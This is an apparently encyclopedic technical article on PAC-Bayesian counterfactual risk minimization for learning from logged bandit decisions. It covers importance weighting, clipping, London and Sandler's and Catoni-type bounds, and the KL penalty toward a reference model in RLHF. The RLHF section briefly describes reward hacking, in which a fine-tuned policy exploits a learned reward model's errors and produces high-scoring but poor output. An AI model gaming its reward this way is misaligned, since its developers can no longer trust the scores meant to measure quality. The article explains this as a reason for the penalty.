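# PAC-Bayesian counterfactual risk minimization and the KL penalty toward a logging policy

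## Learning from logged decisions, and the KL penalty in fine-tuning

PAC-Bayesian counterfactual risk minimization is a method for learning a decision policy from records of an older policy's decisions. For example, a company that has run a recommendation system for a year has a log of what the system displayed, to whom, and who clicked. It wants to use that log to train a better system before any customer sees the new one. The method ranks candidate policies by the performance it can guarantee for them, and the guarantee weakens as a candidate moves away from the older policy. Developers of language models use a rule that looks similar. When they tune a model to score well on a learned measure of quality, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability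 distribution differs from another.

### Feedback for one action at a time

The first rule applies to contextual bandits. In each round, a context x arrives, such as a visitor to a website or a patient in a clinic. A policy π picks an action a from a fixed set with probability π(a|x), and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. Only the chosen action's reward is observed. In supervised learning, by contrast, a labelled photograph shows whether any classifier's prediction for it is correct. The value of a policy, V(π), is its expected reward, and its risk is 1 − V(π).

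In the offline version of the problem, a single logging policy, π0, chose the actions in n recorded rounds. The learner gets each round's context, action and reward, and the probability π0 gave to that action. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in the lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe this as the counterfactual task of estimating what the rewards would have been if another policy, π, had chosen the actions. They also note that if π0 never takes the actions π would take, nobody can work out the value of π from the log, however long it is.

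One way to handle the missing rewards is to fit a reward model to the log and use its predictions for the actions that π0 did not take. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023) call this the direct method in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*. It can fail when the model has the wrong form. Agarwal and Kakade give the example of fitting a linear regression when the true reward is far from linear, in which case the error may not shrink as records accumulate. Most bounds in this field use the other approach, which reweights the records without modelling the reward.

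### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose the new policy takes some action twice as often as the logging policy did. Each record of that action should then count double. The factor is the importance weight, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability (its "propensity") under the logging policy. Inverse propensity scoring averages the recorded rewards with these weights:

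V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π0(aᵢ|xᵢ)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many possible logs. To see why, write r̄(x,a) for the mean reward of action a in context x, and average one weighted reward over the logging policy's choice of action:

Σₐ π0(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π0(a|x)] · r̄(x,a)

= Σₐ π(a|x) · r̄(x,a)

The second line is the expected reward of π in context x. The cancellation needs π0(a|x) to be above zero wherever π(a|x) is.

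A learner has only one log, though, and a single estimate can be far from the true value. For example, suppose there are no contexts and two actions, and the logging policy picks A with probability 0.98 and B with probability 0.02. Rewards are 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, and the log holds 1,000 rounds.

| Policy to evaluate | True value | Weight on a record of B | Standard error of the estimate |
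|---|---|---|---|
| The logging policy itself (B 2% of the time) | 0.402 | 1 | 0.016 |
| B 10% of the time | 0.410 | 5 | 0.020 |
| Always B | 0.500 | 50 | 0.157 |

The logging policy took B about 20 times in the log. When estimating the value of the policy that always picks B, each rewarded record of B adds 50/1,000, or 0.05, to the estimate. The number of such records averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. B's true advantage over the logging policy is 0.098, which is less than one standard error. Evaluating "always B" as precisely as π0 can be evaluated from this log would take about a hundred times as many records. Agarwal and Kakade derive a variance formula showing that, in general, the variance of the estimate scales with the square of the importance weights, so the error stays small only while the two policies make similar choices.

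Clipping reduces variance by replacing logged probabilities below a threshold τ with τ, so that no weight can exceed 1/τ. With τ = 0.1 in the example, the weight on a record of B drops from 50 to 10, and the standard error for "always B" drops from 0.157 to 0.031. Clipping also introduces bias, which is large here, since the clipped estimate averages 0.1 and the true value is 0.5. Because rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower an estimate, so the bias is at least conservative. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in the survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, clip the whole weight instead of the logged probability. Sakhi and colleagues prefer to clip the probability because the estimate then remains linear in π, which their bounds require.

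Learning is harder than evaluation because a learner compares many policies and picks the one that looks best. If there were ten rare actions instead of one, each with a logged probability of 0.02 and a true mean of 0.4, the highest of the ten estimates would typically be a little above 0.6. A learner who trusted that estimate would switch to that action and gain nothing. Swaminathan and Joachims proposed counterfactual risk minimization in 2015 as a remedy. Their method chooses the policy with the lowest upper bound on its risk, so a wide margin of error counts against a policy whose estimate is unreliable. PAC-Bayes theory is one source of such bounds.

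### What a PAC-Bayes bound asserts

The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of their ratio:

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(θ) ln[Q(θ)/P(θ)]

An integral replaces the sum when θ is continuous. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under P. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In the example above, the policy that picks B 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.08 nats from the logging policy, and the policy that always picks B has a divergence of ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The order of the arguments matters, since the divergence of the logging policy from "always B" is infinite because "always B" never picks A.

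"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) starts with a single decision rule that the learner fixes before seeing any data. With high probability, the rule's average loss on n examples is within order 1/√n of its true risk. This guarantee no longer holds if the data helped to choose the rule. If the learner uses the data to choose from a list of M rules, one can require the guarantee to hold for all M at once, which widens the margin by a term that depends on ln M.

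PAC-Bayes bounds extend this remedy to infinite families of rules. The learner fixes a distribution P over decision rules in advance, the prior, and chooses another distribution Q after seeing the data, the posterior. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q need not follow from Bayes' rule. With high probability over the draw of the data, and for every Q simultaneously, the true risk is at most the estimated risk plus a term that grows with KL(Q||P) and shrinks with n. For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest version in Alquier holds with probability at least 1 − δ and reads

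R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + [KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λ/(8n)

Here R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the true and estimated risks, averaged over rules drawn from Q, and λ is a positive number that the learner also fixes in advance. The KL term, KL(Q||P), replaces ln M, and equals it when P is uniform over M rules and Q puts all its probability on one of them.

With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 800, the bound adds a margin of 0.02 to the estimated risk of a posterior 5 nats from the prior. For a posterior 500 nats away, the margin is 0.64, which makes the bound close to useless. The bound holds for every Q at once, so the learner can search through any number of posteriors, even for the one that minimizes the bound, and still rely on the bound for the one it picks.

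To apply this to bandits, Sakhi and colleagues treat a policy as a mixture of deterministic decision rules, where each decision is made by drawing a rule from Q and taking the action it prescribes. They prove that every policy can be represented this way if the family of rules is rich enough. The natural prior P is then a distribution that reproduces the logging policy, and KL(Q||P) measures how far the new policy has moved from it. Because the risk is now estimated from weighted records, the margin also depends on the size of the weights.

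For a linear bound like the one above, the minimizing posterior has a closed form:

Q(θ) ∝ P(θ) · exp(−λ R̂(θ))

The posterior weights each rule by its prior probability times a factor that falls exponentially with its estimated risk. Flynn and colleagues give the same formula for bandits in terms of reward, with the factor exp(λ × estimated reward). The posterior stays close to the prior when λ is small and depends mostly on the estimates when λ is large.

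### Fine-tuning against a learned reward

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action, although there are far too many possible responses to list. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts such a model toward responses that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the recipe that became standard around the release of ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to follow instructions by imitating written examples. They then collect comparisons, in which a judge marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts and the last stage used 31,000.

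The reward model r̂ assigns a number to each pair of prompt and response. Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference, under which the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂))])

A one-point lead thus means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training finds the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities. If the scores span a finite range, one can shift and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.

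In the last stage the model generates responses and the reward model scores them, but the model does not simply maximize the score. The standard objective is

maximize E[r̂(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x))]

with prompts x from a training set and responses y from the policy π itself. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, most often the instruction-tuned model from the first stage, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward charged per nat of divergence. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations usually apply the reward score once, at the end of the response, and spread the penalty over the tokens (the word fragments of which the response consists). Each token costs β times the difference between its log-probability under π and under π_ref. The charge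 is therefore heavy where the new model favours text that the reference model finds improbable.

This objective has a closed-form optimum too. Define

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π || π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π_β. The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted exponentially by the learned reward.

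The two-action example shows how β controls the effect of the reward model, including its errors, on the policy. Suppose the reference policy picks B 2% of the time, and the reward model gives A and B their true means of 0.4 and 0.5. The optimal policy then picks B 5% of the time with β = 0.1 and 75% of the time with β = 0.02. If the reward model instead overrates B by 0.157, the standard error from the table, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 picks B 21% of the time.

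The usual reason for the penalty is to protect against such errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard explanation that a policy that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's mistakes. Lambert lists the symptoms of this over-optimization, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical arguments that read well but end in badly wrong answers. A second reason, which has little to do with estimation, is to preserve the model's linguistic competence. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) names this reason alongside preventing reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without the quality that the scores should measure.

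According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty as of 2026, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. The rewards for these models come from checking answers, in mathematics for example, and are less prone to over-optimization. Their longer training runs also benefit from more freedom to explore.

The two optima have the same form. One is a prior times exp(λ × estimated reward), and the other is a reference policy times exp(learned reward/β), so 1/β corresponds to λ. Flynn and colleagues point out that the match is exact when there are no contexts, each decision rule is a single action, and the prior is the logging policy. P and Q are then themselves policies, and minimizing the linear bound means maximizing the estimated reward minus KL(π||π0)/λ. They count Proximal Policy Optimization, which RLHF developers adopted early, among the methods based on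 this principle. With contexts, the bound penalizes divergence between distributions over decision rules or parameters (the parameter KL), whereas fine-tuning penalizes divergence between distributions over responses (the output KL).

For logged decisions, the KL penalty comes from a proven guarantee that still holds after searching for the best policy. A good choice of λ also grows roughly with √n, so the penalty per nat, 1/λ, ought to fall as data accumulate. In fine-tuning, developers choose β, and they usually justify the penalty with the informal argument about exploitable errors. Does the guarantee for logged decisions justify the penalty in fine-tuning, or do the two formulas only look alike?

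## The statistical case for staying near the logging policy

In the earlier example, ten rare actions and a common one all have a true mean reward of 0.4. The rare action with the highest estimate looks better only because its estimate is noisy. In a log of 1,000 rounds, its estimated reward is about 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.17. The logging policy's estimated reward is close to 0.4, with a standard error of 0.015.

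### Penalizing a noisy estimate

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, account for this difference in precision by proving a guarantee whose margin is wider for policies with noisier estimates.

The proof rests on an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the sample variance of its terms. Here the terms are the weighted rewards wᵢrᵢ, with every weight capped at a number M that plays the same role as 1/τ. Let V̂(π) be their average and S²(π) their sample variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class that the learner searches satisfies

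V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − √(18 · S²(π) · C/n) − 15 · M · C/(n − 1)

where C = ln(10N/δ). The number N, a covering number, measures how rich the class is. Roughly, it counts the policies that remain after merging all those that give nearly the same terms on every record.

Only the first two terms on the right differ from one policy to another. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore drop the last one, fold the constants into a single coefficient c, and choose the policy that maximizes

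V̂(π) − c · √(S²(π)/n)

The square root is the estimated standard error, so this rule ranks policies by their estimated reward minus c standard errors. In the example, c = 1 is too small, because the lucky rare action still scores higher than the logging policy, 0.43 to 0.38. With c = 2, it scores lower, 0.26 to 0.37, and the learner stays with the logging policy.

Users have to tune c because the theorem's constants are too large to be useful at this scale. With weights capped at 50 and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound is about 4 in this example, even for a class that contains a single policy, while rewards are at most 1.

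A policy can also get a low variance by avoiding the logged actions. Suppose the system could take a twelfth action that does not appear in the log. For the policy that always takes it, every weight is zero, so the estimated reward and the sample variance are zero, and so is the score for any value of c. Once c exceeds about 26, the logging policy's score falls below zero, and the policy that always takes the twelfth action scores higher. As a rule of thumb, Swaminathan and Joachims suggest keeping c small enough that π0 scores better than a policy that avoids every logged action.

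The scale of the feedback matters for the same reason. If the log recorded losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, a policy that avoided every logged action would have an estimated loss of zero, the best possible. *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), a longer journal version of the paper, recommends shifting the scale so that the worst outcome counts as zero. An action missing from the log then counts as the worst outcome. Rewards between 0 and 1 need no shift because their worst value is already zero.

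The Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models (POEM) applies the rule. It searches over softmax policies, which take action a with probability proportional to exp(w·φ(x,a)), where φ(x,a) is a list of features of the context x and action a, and w is a vector of weights. The standard error depends on all records at once, which makes it awkward to optimize a few records at a time. POEM therefore replaces it with an upper bound that is a sum over records, and recomputes the bound before each pass through the data.

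Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four data sets in which each item can have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the labelled items, had it guess the labels of every item four times, and recorded only how many labels each guess got wrong. They repeated this procedure ten times. The average results on test items, converted into the share of labels that a policy gets right, were as follows.

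| Data set (possible labels) | Logging policy | Weighted estimate, no variance penalty | POEM | Trained on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (6) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Yeast (14) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| TMC (22) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| LYRL (4) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

POEM's advantage over the unpenalized estimate was statistically significant on all four data sets, but its size depended on the optimizer. The table shows results from training on small batches of records. With an optimizer that processes all records at once, the advantage grew on Yeast and TMC but shrank to 0.004 on Scene and to less than 0.001 on LYRL. Most of the difference the table shows on Scene and LYRL therefore probably came from the optimization and not from better control of the variance.

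Another experiment tested POEM on LYRL with increasingly deterministic logging policies. POEM outperformed the logging policy as long as some randomness remained. When almost none did, POEM only matched the policy that always takes the logging policy's most probable action, because the log contained hardly any information about alternatives.

### A bound that contains the KL divergence

The variance penalty discourages policies far from π0, but it does not measure the distance. The guarantee behind it also contains N, which nobody can compute even for simple policy classes, as Sakhi and colleagues point out. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2019) uses PAC-Bayes theory to derive a bound in which the KL divergence replaces ln N.

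The first step is to describe a policy as a mixture of deterministic decision rules, the representation that Sakhi and colleagues later adopted. If rule h assigns the action h(x) to context x, the policy π_Q that corresponds to a distribution Q over rules is

π_Q(a|x) = probability that h(x) = a when h is drawn from Q

The second step is to find a loss for a single rule on a single record. McAllester's bound, the PAC-Bayes result that they apply, requires losses between 0 and 1, and weighted rewards can be as large as 1/τ. London and Sandler multiply by τ to bring them back into range. For a record with context x, action a, logged probability p and reward r, the loss of rule h is

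L(h) = 1 − τ · r / max(p, τ) if h(x) = a, and L(h) = 1 otherwise

A rule that disagrees with the logged action has a loss of 1. If the rule agrees and the action was fully rewarded, the loss is 0 when the action was rare (p ≤ τ) and between 0 and 1 when it was more common. For example, with τ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the loss is 0.8.

The loss, averaged over all records and over rules drawn from Q, equals 1 − τ · V̂_τ(π_Q), where V̂_τ is the clipped estimate of the policy's reward. This holds because the clipped estimate is linear in the policy. The estimate also has to be an average of independent terms, so London and Sandler could not use the self-normalized estimate, which Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) proposed in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* to fix a severe problem with the usual estimate. The self-normalized estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead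 of by n, so each term depends on every record.

The expected loss is at least 1 − τ · V(π_Q), because clipping can only lower the estimated reward. An upper bound on the expected loss therefore gives a lower bound on the true reward.

Third, McAllester's bound links the expected loss to the average loss. For any prior P fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for all Q at once that

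expected loss ≤ average loss + √(2 · average loss · K) + 2K

where K = [KL(Q||P) + ln(n/δ)]/(n − 1). Unlike the linear bound given earlier, it has no λ to fix in advance. The margin is small when the average loss is near zero and largest when it is near one.

The last step is to insert the average loss and divide everything by τ. With R̂_τ = 1 − V̂_τ for the estimated risk, the result is London and Sandler's Theorem 1. For any τ and δ between 0 and 1 and any prior P fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the log, every Q satisfies

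R(π_Q) ≤ R̂_τ(π_Q) + √{ 2 · [R̂_τ(π_Q) − 1 + 1/τ] · [KL(Q||P) + ln(n/δ)] / [τ(n − 1)] } + 2 · [KL(Q||P) + ln(n/δ)] / [τ(n − 1)]

A learner who wants a strong guarantee must therefore find a Q with a high estimated reward that is not far from P.

### The logging policy as prior

PAC-Bayes theory requires that P not depend on the records in the log. The logging policy meets this condition because it predates the log. It influenced the data, but the condition only rules out the data influencing P. London and Sandler point out that one can even think of P as generating the log, by drawing a rule from P in each round and recording the action it prescribes. A logging policy trained on earlier data also qualifies, provided the log does not include those data.

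The theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance, so it does not itself favour centring the prior on the logging policy π0. With a prior that corresponds to choosing at random, the same KL term would pull the new policy toward randomness. The proof uses the logging policy only in the importance weights, through the logged probabilities and τ, and the theorem's limit on the size of those weights is the same however closely the new policy resembles π0. London and Sandler centre the prior on π0 because a deployed system is usually better than random and so makes a good starting point. They add that staying close to π0 also keeps the variance of the estimate low. The variance penalty is based only on this second reason.

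### The bound in numbers

Suppose the log holds 100,000 rounds, δ is 0.05, and the learner has found a policy with an estimated reward of 0.6 at a divergence of 10 nats from the prior. Then ln(n/δ) is 14.5, and K is 24.5/99,999, or 0.000245. With τ = 0.1, the square-root term is

√(2 · 9.4 · 0.00245) = 0.215

and the last term is 0.005. The policy's true reward is thus at least 0.6 − 0.22, or about 0.38. The table gives the guarantee for other cases with the same estimated reward.

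| KL(Q‖P), in nats | Guaranteed reward, τ = 0.1 | Guaranteed reward, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | −1.13 |
| 10 | 0.38 | −1.66 |
| 100 | 0.11 | −4.40 |

A guaranteed reward below zero is vacuous because rewards are never negative. With τ = 0.01, the bound is vacuous even for a policy that has not moved from the prior. Bringing the guarantee at 10 nats back up to 0.38 would take about 12 million rounds.

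The KL term accounts for little of the margin at moderate distances from the prior. Moving 10 nats away lowers the guarantee from 0.43 to 0.38, but the drop from 0.6 to 0.43 occurs with no movement. If the prior P reproduces the logging policy, a policy at zero divergence is the logging policy. The plain average of its 100,000 recorded rewards then gives its value to within about 0.004, while the bound's margin is 0.17.

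The rescaling causes this loss. With τ = 0.1 and an estimated reward of 0.6, the average loss in McAllester's bound is 0.94, close to the top of the range, where the bound is weakest. Dividing by τ at the end multiplies the margin by ten. With τ = 0.01, the average loss is 0.994 and the factor is one hundred. London and Sandler note that the square-root term vanishes when the estimated reward reaches its maximum of 1/τ, but that would require an estimate of 10 or 100 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. They also concede that the bound of Swaminathan and Joachims may be tighter, since it depends on the variance, which can be smaller than the average loss.

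Theorem 1 requires τ to be fixed in advance, so a learner cannot choose the τ that gives the best guarantee after seeing the log. London and Sandler prove a second version that holds for all values of τ at once, but its constants are larger. In the example with τ = 0.1 and 10 nats, it guarantees a reward of 0.13, compared with 0.38 under Theorem 1. Later PAC-Bayes bounds are considerably tighter.

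### From KL divergence to a squared distance

To turn the theorem into a training method, London and Sandler need a family of policies for which the KL term is easy to compute. They use softmax policies, as POEM does. A softmax policy is already a distribution over deterministic rules. If one adds independent standard Gumbel noise to each action's score w·φ(x,a) and takes the action with the highest total, each action is chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

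The weights must be random as well. If Q put all its probability on one weight vector and P on another, the divergence between them would be infinite. London and Sandler let Q draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² in each of d coordinates. The prior P has the logging policy's weights μ0 as its mean and a variance of σ0². The Gumbel noise is the same in both and contributes nothing to the divergence. For a single coordinate, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

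ln[Q(w)/P(w)] = ln(σ0/σ) − (w − μ)²/(2σ²) + (w − μ0)²/(2σ0²)

When w comes from Q, the average of (w − μ)² is σ², and the average of (w − μ0)² is σ² + (μ − μ0)². Inserting these and adding up the coordinates gives

KL(Q||P) = ‖μ − μ0‖²/(2σ0²) + (d/2) · [ln(σ0²/σ²) + σ²/σ0² − 1]

The first term is the squared distance between the new weights, μ, and the logging policy's weights, μ0. The second term does not depend on μ, so for fixed variances the KL penalty is a squared-distance penalty. Ordinary L2 regularization, a common way to prevent overfitting, penalizes the squared distance from zero. London and Sandler's penalty, which they call logging policy regularization, penalizes the squared distance from μ0 instead.

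The penalty also limits how far the new policy's behaviour can drift from the logging policy's. London and Sandler show that, in any context, the KL divergence between two softmax policies' action distributions is at most a constant times the distance between the policies' weights. They compare their penalty with trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the action distribution can change in each update.

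The second term in the divergence can be very large. Random weights make a policy's action probabilities hard to compute, so London and Sandler use a lower bound on each probability, equal to exp(−σ²B²/2) times the softmax probability at the mean weights μ, where B is the greatest length of a feature vector. Using this bound shrinks the estimated reward by the same factor, so σ² has to be small to keep the reduction negligible. They suggest a value of order 1/n, but a small σ² makes ln(σ0²/σ²) large. One of their experiments uses 784-pixel images in 10 categories, and one weight for each pixel and category makes 7,840 weights. With about 59,000 records, σ² = 1/n and σ0² = 1, the second term is about 39,000 nats, even if μ equals μ0. In the numerical example with τ = 0.1, the guarantee fell to zero at about 155 nats.

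Making the two variances equal removes the term, but if both are 1/n, the first term becomes n‖μ − μ0‖²/2. This grows in proportion to the number of logged examples, so more data no longer tighten the bound. London and Sandler acknowledge that the bound is vacuous in that case. For models of this size, the theorem can therefore guide the choice of penalty but cannot guarantee anything about the resulting policy.

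### Two training objectives

The square-root term makes the bound awkward to minimize. London and Sandler note that it is the geometric mean of two quantities, 1/τ − V̂_τ and the last term of the bound, and a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. The whole bound is therefore at most one and a half times the sum of the two. For fixed variances, minimizing that sum means choosing μ to maximize

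V̂_τ(μ) − ‖μ − μ0‖²/[σ0² τ(n − 1)]

Here V̂_τ(μ) is the clipped estimate for the softmax policy with weights μ, up to the shrinkage factor. This first objective can have several local optima, and an optimizer may get stuck in a poor one. The second objective replaces each action probability with its logarithm:

(1/n) Σᵢ [rᵢ/max(pᵢ, τ)] · ln π_μ(aᵢ|xᵢ) − ‖μ − μ0‖²/[σ0² τ(n − 1)]

Because ln v is smaller than v, maximizing this expression maximizes a lower bound on the reward. The expression has a single global optimum, which standard methods find reliably. Maximizing it amounts to ordinary classification with the logged actions as labels, where rare rewarded actions get a large weight and unrewarded actions get none. The logarithm also penalizes the new policy for abandoning any action that earned a reward, since ln v falls without limit as v approaches zero.

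In both objectives, the penalty for distance from the logging policy shrinks as n grows. In practice, London and Sandler replace the factor in front of ‖μ − μ0‖² with a coefficient that they tune on the logged data. They describe this as equivalent to tuning the prior's variance σ0². Sakhi and colleagues later objected that the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the tuned objectives.

### Experiments with image labels

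London and Sandler tested both objectives on two sets of labelled images. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in 10 categories, and CIFAR-100 contains colour pictures of objects in 100. For CIFAR-100, they replaced the raw pixels with 2,048 features from ResNet-50, a network already trained on a larger image collection.

They trained a softmax logging policy on 1,000 randomly chosen images with their true labels. The policy then guessed a label for each of the remaining training images, 59,000 for Fashion-MNIST and 49,000 for CIFAR-100. A correct guess earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the new policies learned only from these guesses and rewards. The researchers repeated this with 10 random splits and set τ to 0.01. They tuned the penalty coefficients by cross-validation on the log, training on part of it and estimating the reward on the rest. The table shows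 the average reward on test images, which is the probability that the policy picks the correct label.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Ordinary L2 penalty (distance from zero) | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| POEM | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| Distance from μ0, first objective | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Distance from μ0, second objective | 0.798 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, POEM scored slightly higher than London and Sandler's two methods, but the differences were not statistically significant. On CIFAR-100, London and Sandler's methods did much better than the logging policy that produced the data, while POEM and the ordinary L2 penalty did worse than that policy.

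Some of the improvement over the logging policy requires no learning from rewards. The logging policy chooses labels at random, and always taking its most probable label would have raised its reward from 0.377 to 0.480 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.512 to 0.710 on Fashion-MNIST. The policy trained with the second objective reached 0.627 and 0.83 when it also always took its most probable label. Training therefore did more than make the logging policy less random, but the lead on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 0.24 to 0.15 in this comparison.

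The CIFAR-100 result is also weak evidence about variance. All methods began training from zero weights, which correspond to guessing at random. The penalty toward μ0 gave the two new methods what the logging policy had learned from 1,000 true labels, spread over 100 categories. POEM had to learn from rewards alone, and it received one for fewer than two in five guesses. London and Sandler explain their methods' success by saying both that closeness to π0 protects against overfitting and that π0 is a good place to start. Starting POEM from μ0 would have helped to separate these explanations, but they do not report such an experiment.

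Their other experiments suggest that the starting point matters. On Fashion-MNIST, they compared the penalty toward μ0 with the ordinary L2 penalty at strengths from one millionth to 1, and the penalty toward μ0 gave a higher reward at every strength. When the penalties were very strong, L2 reduced the new policy to random guessing, while the penalty toward μ0 reduced it to the logging policy. As the researchers made the logging policy more random, the advantage of staying near it gradually disappeared.

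When the logging policy was worse than random, the penalty toward it did more harm than the ordinary L2 penalty. London and Sandler consider this case unlikely in practice, because nobody has a reason to deploy such a policy, and the log can be used to compare the logging policy with random choice. The statistical argument for staying close applies to good and bad logging policies alike, because policies close to either are equally easy to evaluate from the log, so a learner who stays close to a bad one gets a reliable estimate of a low reward.

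### When the logging policy is unknown

The penalty requires the logging policy's weights μ0, which may be unavailable, for example because engineers have lost the old model or changed the features since. London and Sandler propose first fitting a softmax model to the logged contexts and actions, ignoring the rewards, so that it predicts what the logging policy would do. They then train the new policy with rewards as before, using the fitted weights μ̂0 in place of μ0.

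The prior must not depend on the log, but μ̂0 does, so the proof centres the prior on the average value of μ̂0 over all possible logs. This average is unknown, but it does not vary with the particular log. Because μ̂0 is fitted with an L2 penalty, replacing one of the n records changes it by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. It is therefore very likely to lie within a distance of order 1/√n of its average. The bound then holds with ‖μ − μ0‖ replaced by ‖μ − μ̂0‖ plus a correction of that order.

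The two objectives performed almost as well with estimated weights as with the true ones. The first reached a reward of 0.795 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.546 on CIFAR-100, and the second matched its earlier results of 0.798 and 0.614. The recorded actions therefore contained the useful information in μ0, even without their rewards. On CIFAR-100 the logging policy chose the correct label from 100 categories 38% of the time, so its actions alone contain a good deal of information about the correct labels.

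The procedure recovers the centre of the penalty, but computing the importance weights still requires the probability that the logging policy gave to each recorded action. In these experiments, the log contained those probabilities. If a log lacks them, the fitted model could also be used to estimate them, but London and Sandler offer no guarantee for that case. Such a guarantee would require assumptions about the true logging policy.

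## Bounds tight enough to certify an improvement

Once users tune the penalty coefficient in POEM or in London and Sandler's objectives, the guarantee no longer applies, and the resulting policy may be worse than the logging policy. Sakhi and colleagues also object that the records held out to compare coefficients can't be used for training and, more seriously, that users must choose the final policy with the same noisy estimate that the penalty was meant to guard against.

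In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) measured how often such a choice goes wrong. In each of 110 runs on 11 data sets, they chose among four policies: a deliberately flawed logging policy, a nearly ideal policy, and two policies trained on part of the log. Picking the policy with the highest importance-weighted estimate gave a policy worse than the logging policy in 11 runs, and picking by the self-normalized estimate did so in 10. Picking the policy with the highest guaranteed reward, under a bound described below, never did. This last method also selected the best of the four policies in 86 runs, compared with 75 for the importance-weighted estimate and 85 for the self-normalized one.

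### Deploying a policy only with a guarantee

To fix this, Sakhi and colleagues proposed in 2023 to maximize the guaranteed reward itself. Let L(π) be a lower bound on V(π) that holds for all policies at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner finds the policy with the highest L(π) and computes its guaranteed improvement, L(π) − V(π0). The plain average of the recorded rewards gives V(π0) almost exactly. If the guaranteed improvement is positive, the learner deploys the new policy. Otherwise, it keeps the logging policy and collects more data.

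This strategy uses every record for training and has no penalty coefficient to tune. Apart from the small error in V(π0), it deploys a policy worse than π0 with probability at most δ. But it is only useful if the bound is tight. In the earlier example, a learner with 100,000 records found a policy with an estimated reward of 0.6 at 10 nats from the prior, and London and Sandler's bound with τ = 0.1 guaranteed a reward of at least 0.38. If the logging policy's reward is 0.5, the learner has to keep it, even though the new policy's estimated reward is 0.1 higher.

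### A tighter bound for the clipped estimate

Sakhi and colleagues keep the clipped estimate but replace McAllester's bound with one due to Olivier Catoni. Write

K = [KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n

For any τ and any prior P fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q and every λ > 0 satisfy

V(π_Q) ≥ [exp(λτ · V̂_τ(π_Q) − K) − 1] / [τ(e^λ − 1)]

The learner can therefore try many values of λ after seeing the log and keep the best guarantee. In the example, ln(2√n/δ) is 9.4, so K is 19.4/100,000, or 0.000194. With λ = 0.08, the numerator is 0.00462 and the denominator is 0.00833, so the guaranteed reward is 0.55. This certifies an improvement over a logging policy that earns 0.5.

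The table compares the two bounds for the same estimated reward of 0.6.

| KL(Q‖P), in nats | London and Sandler, τ = 0.1 | Catoni-type, τ = 0.1 | London and Sandler, τ = 0.01 | Catoni-type, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −1.13 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | −1.66 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.50 | −4.40 | 0.31 |

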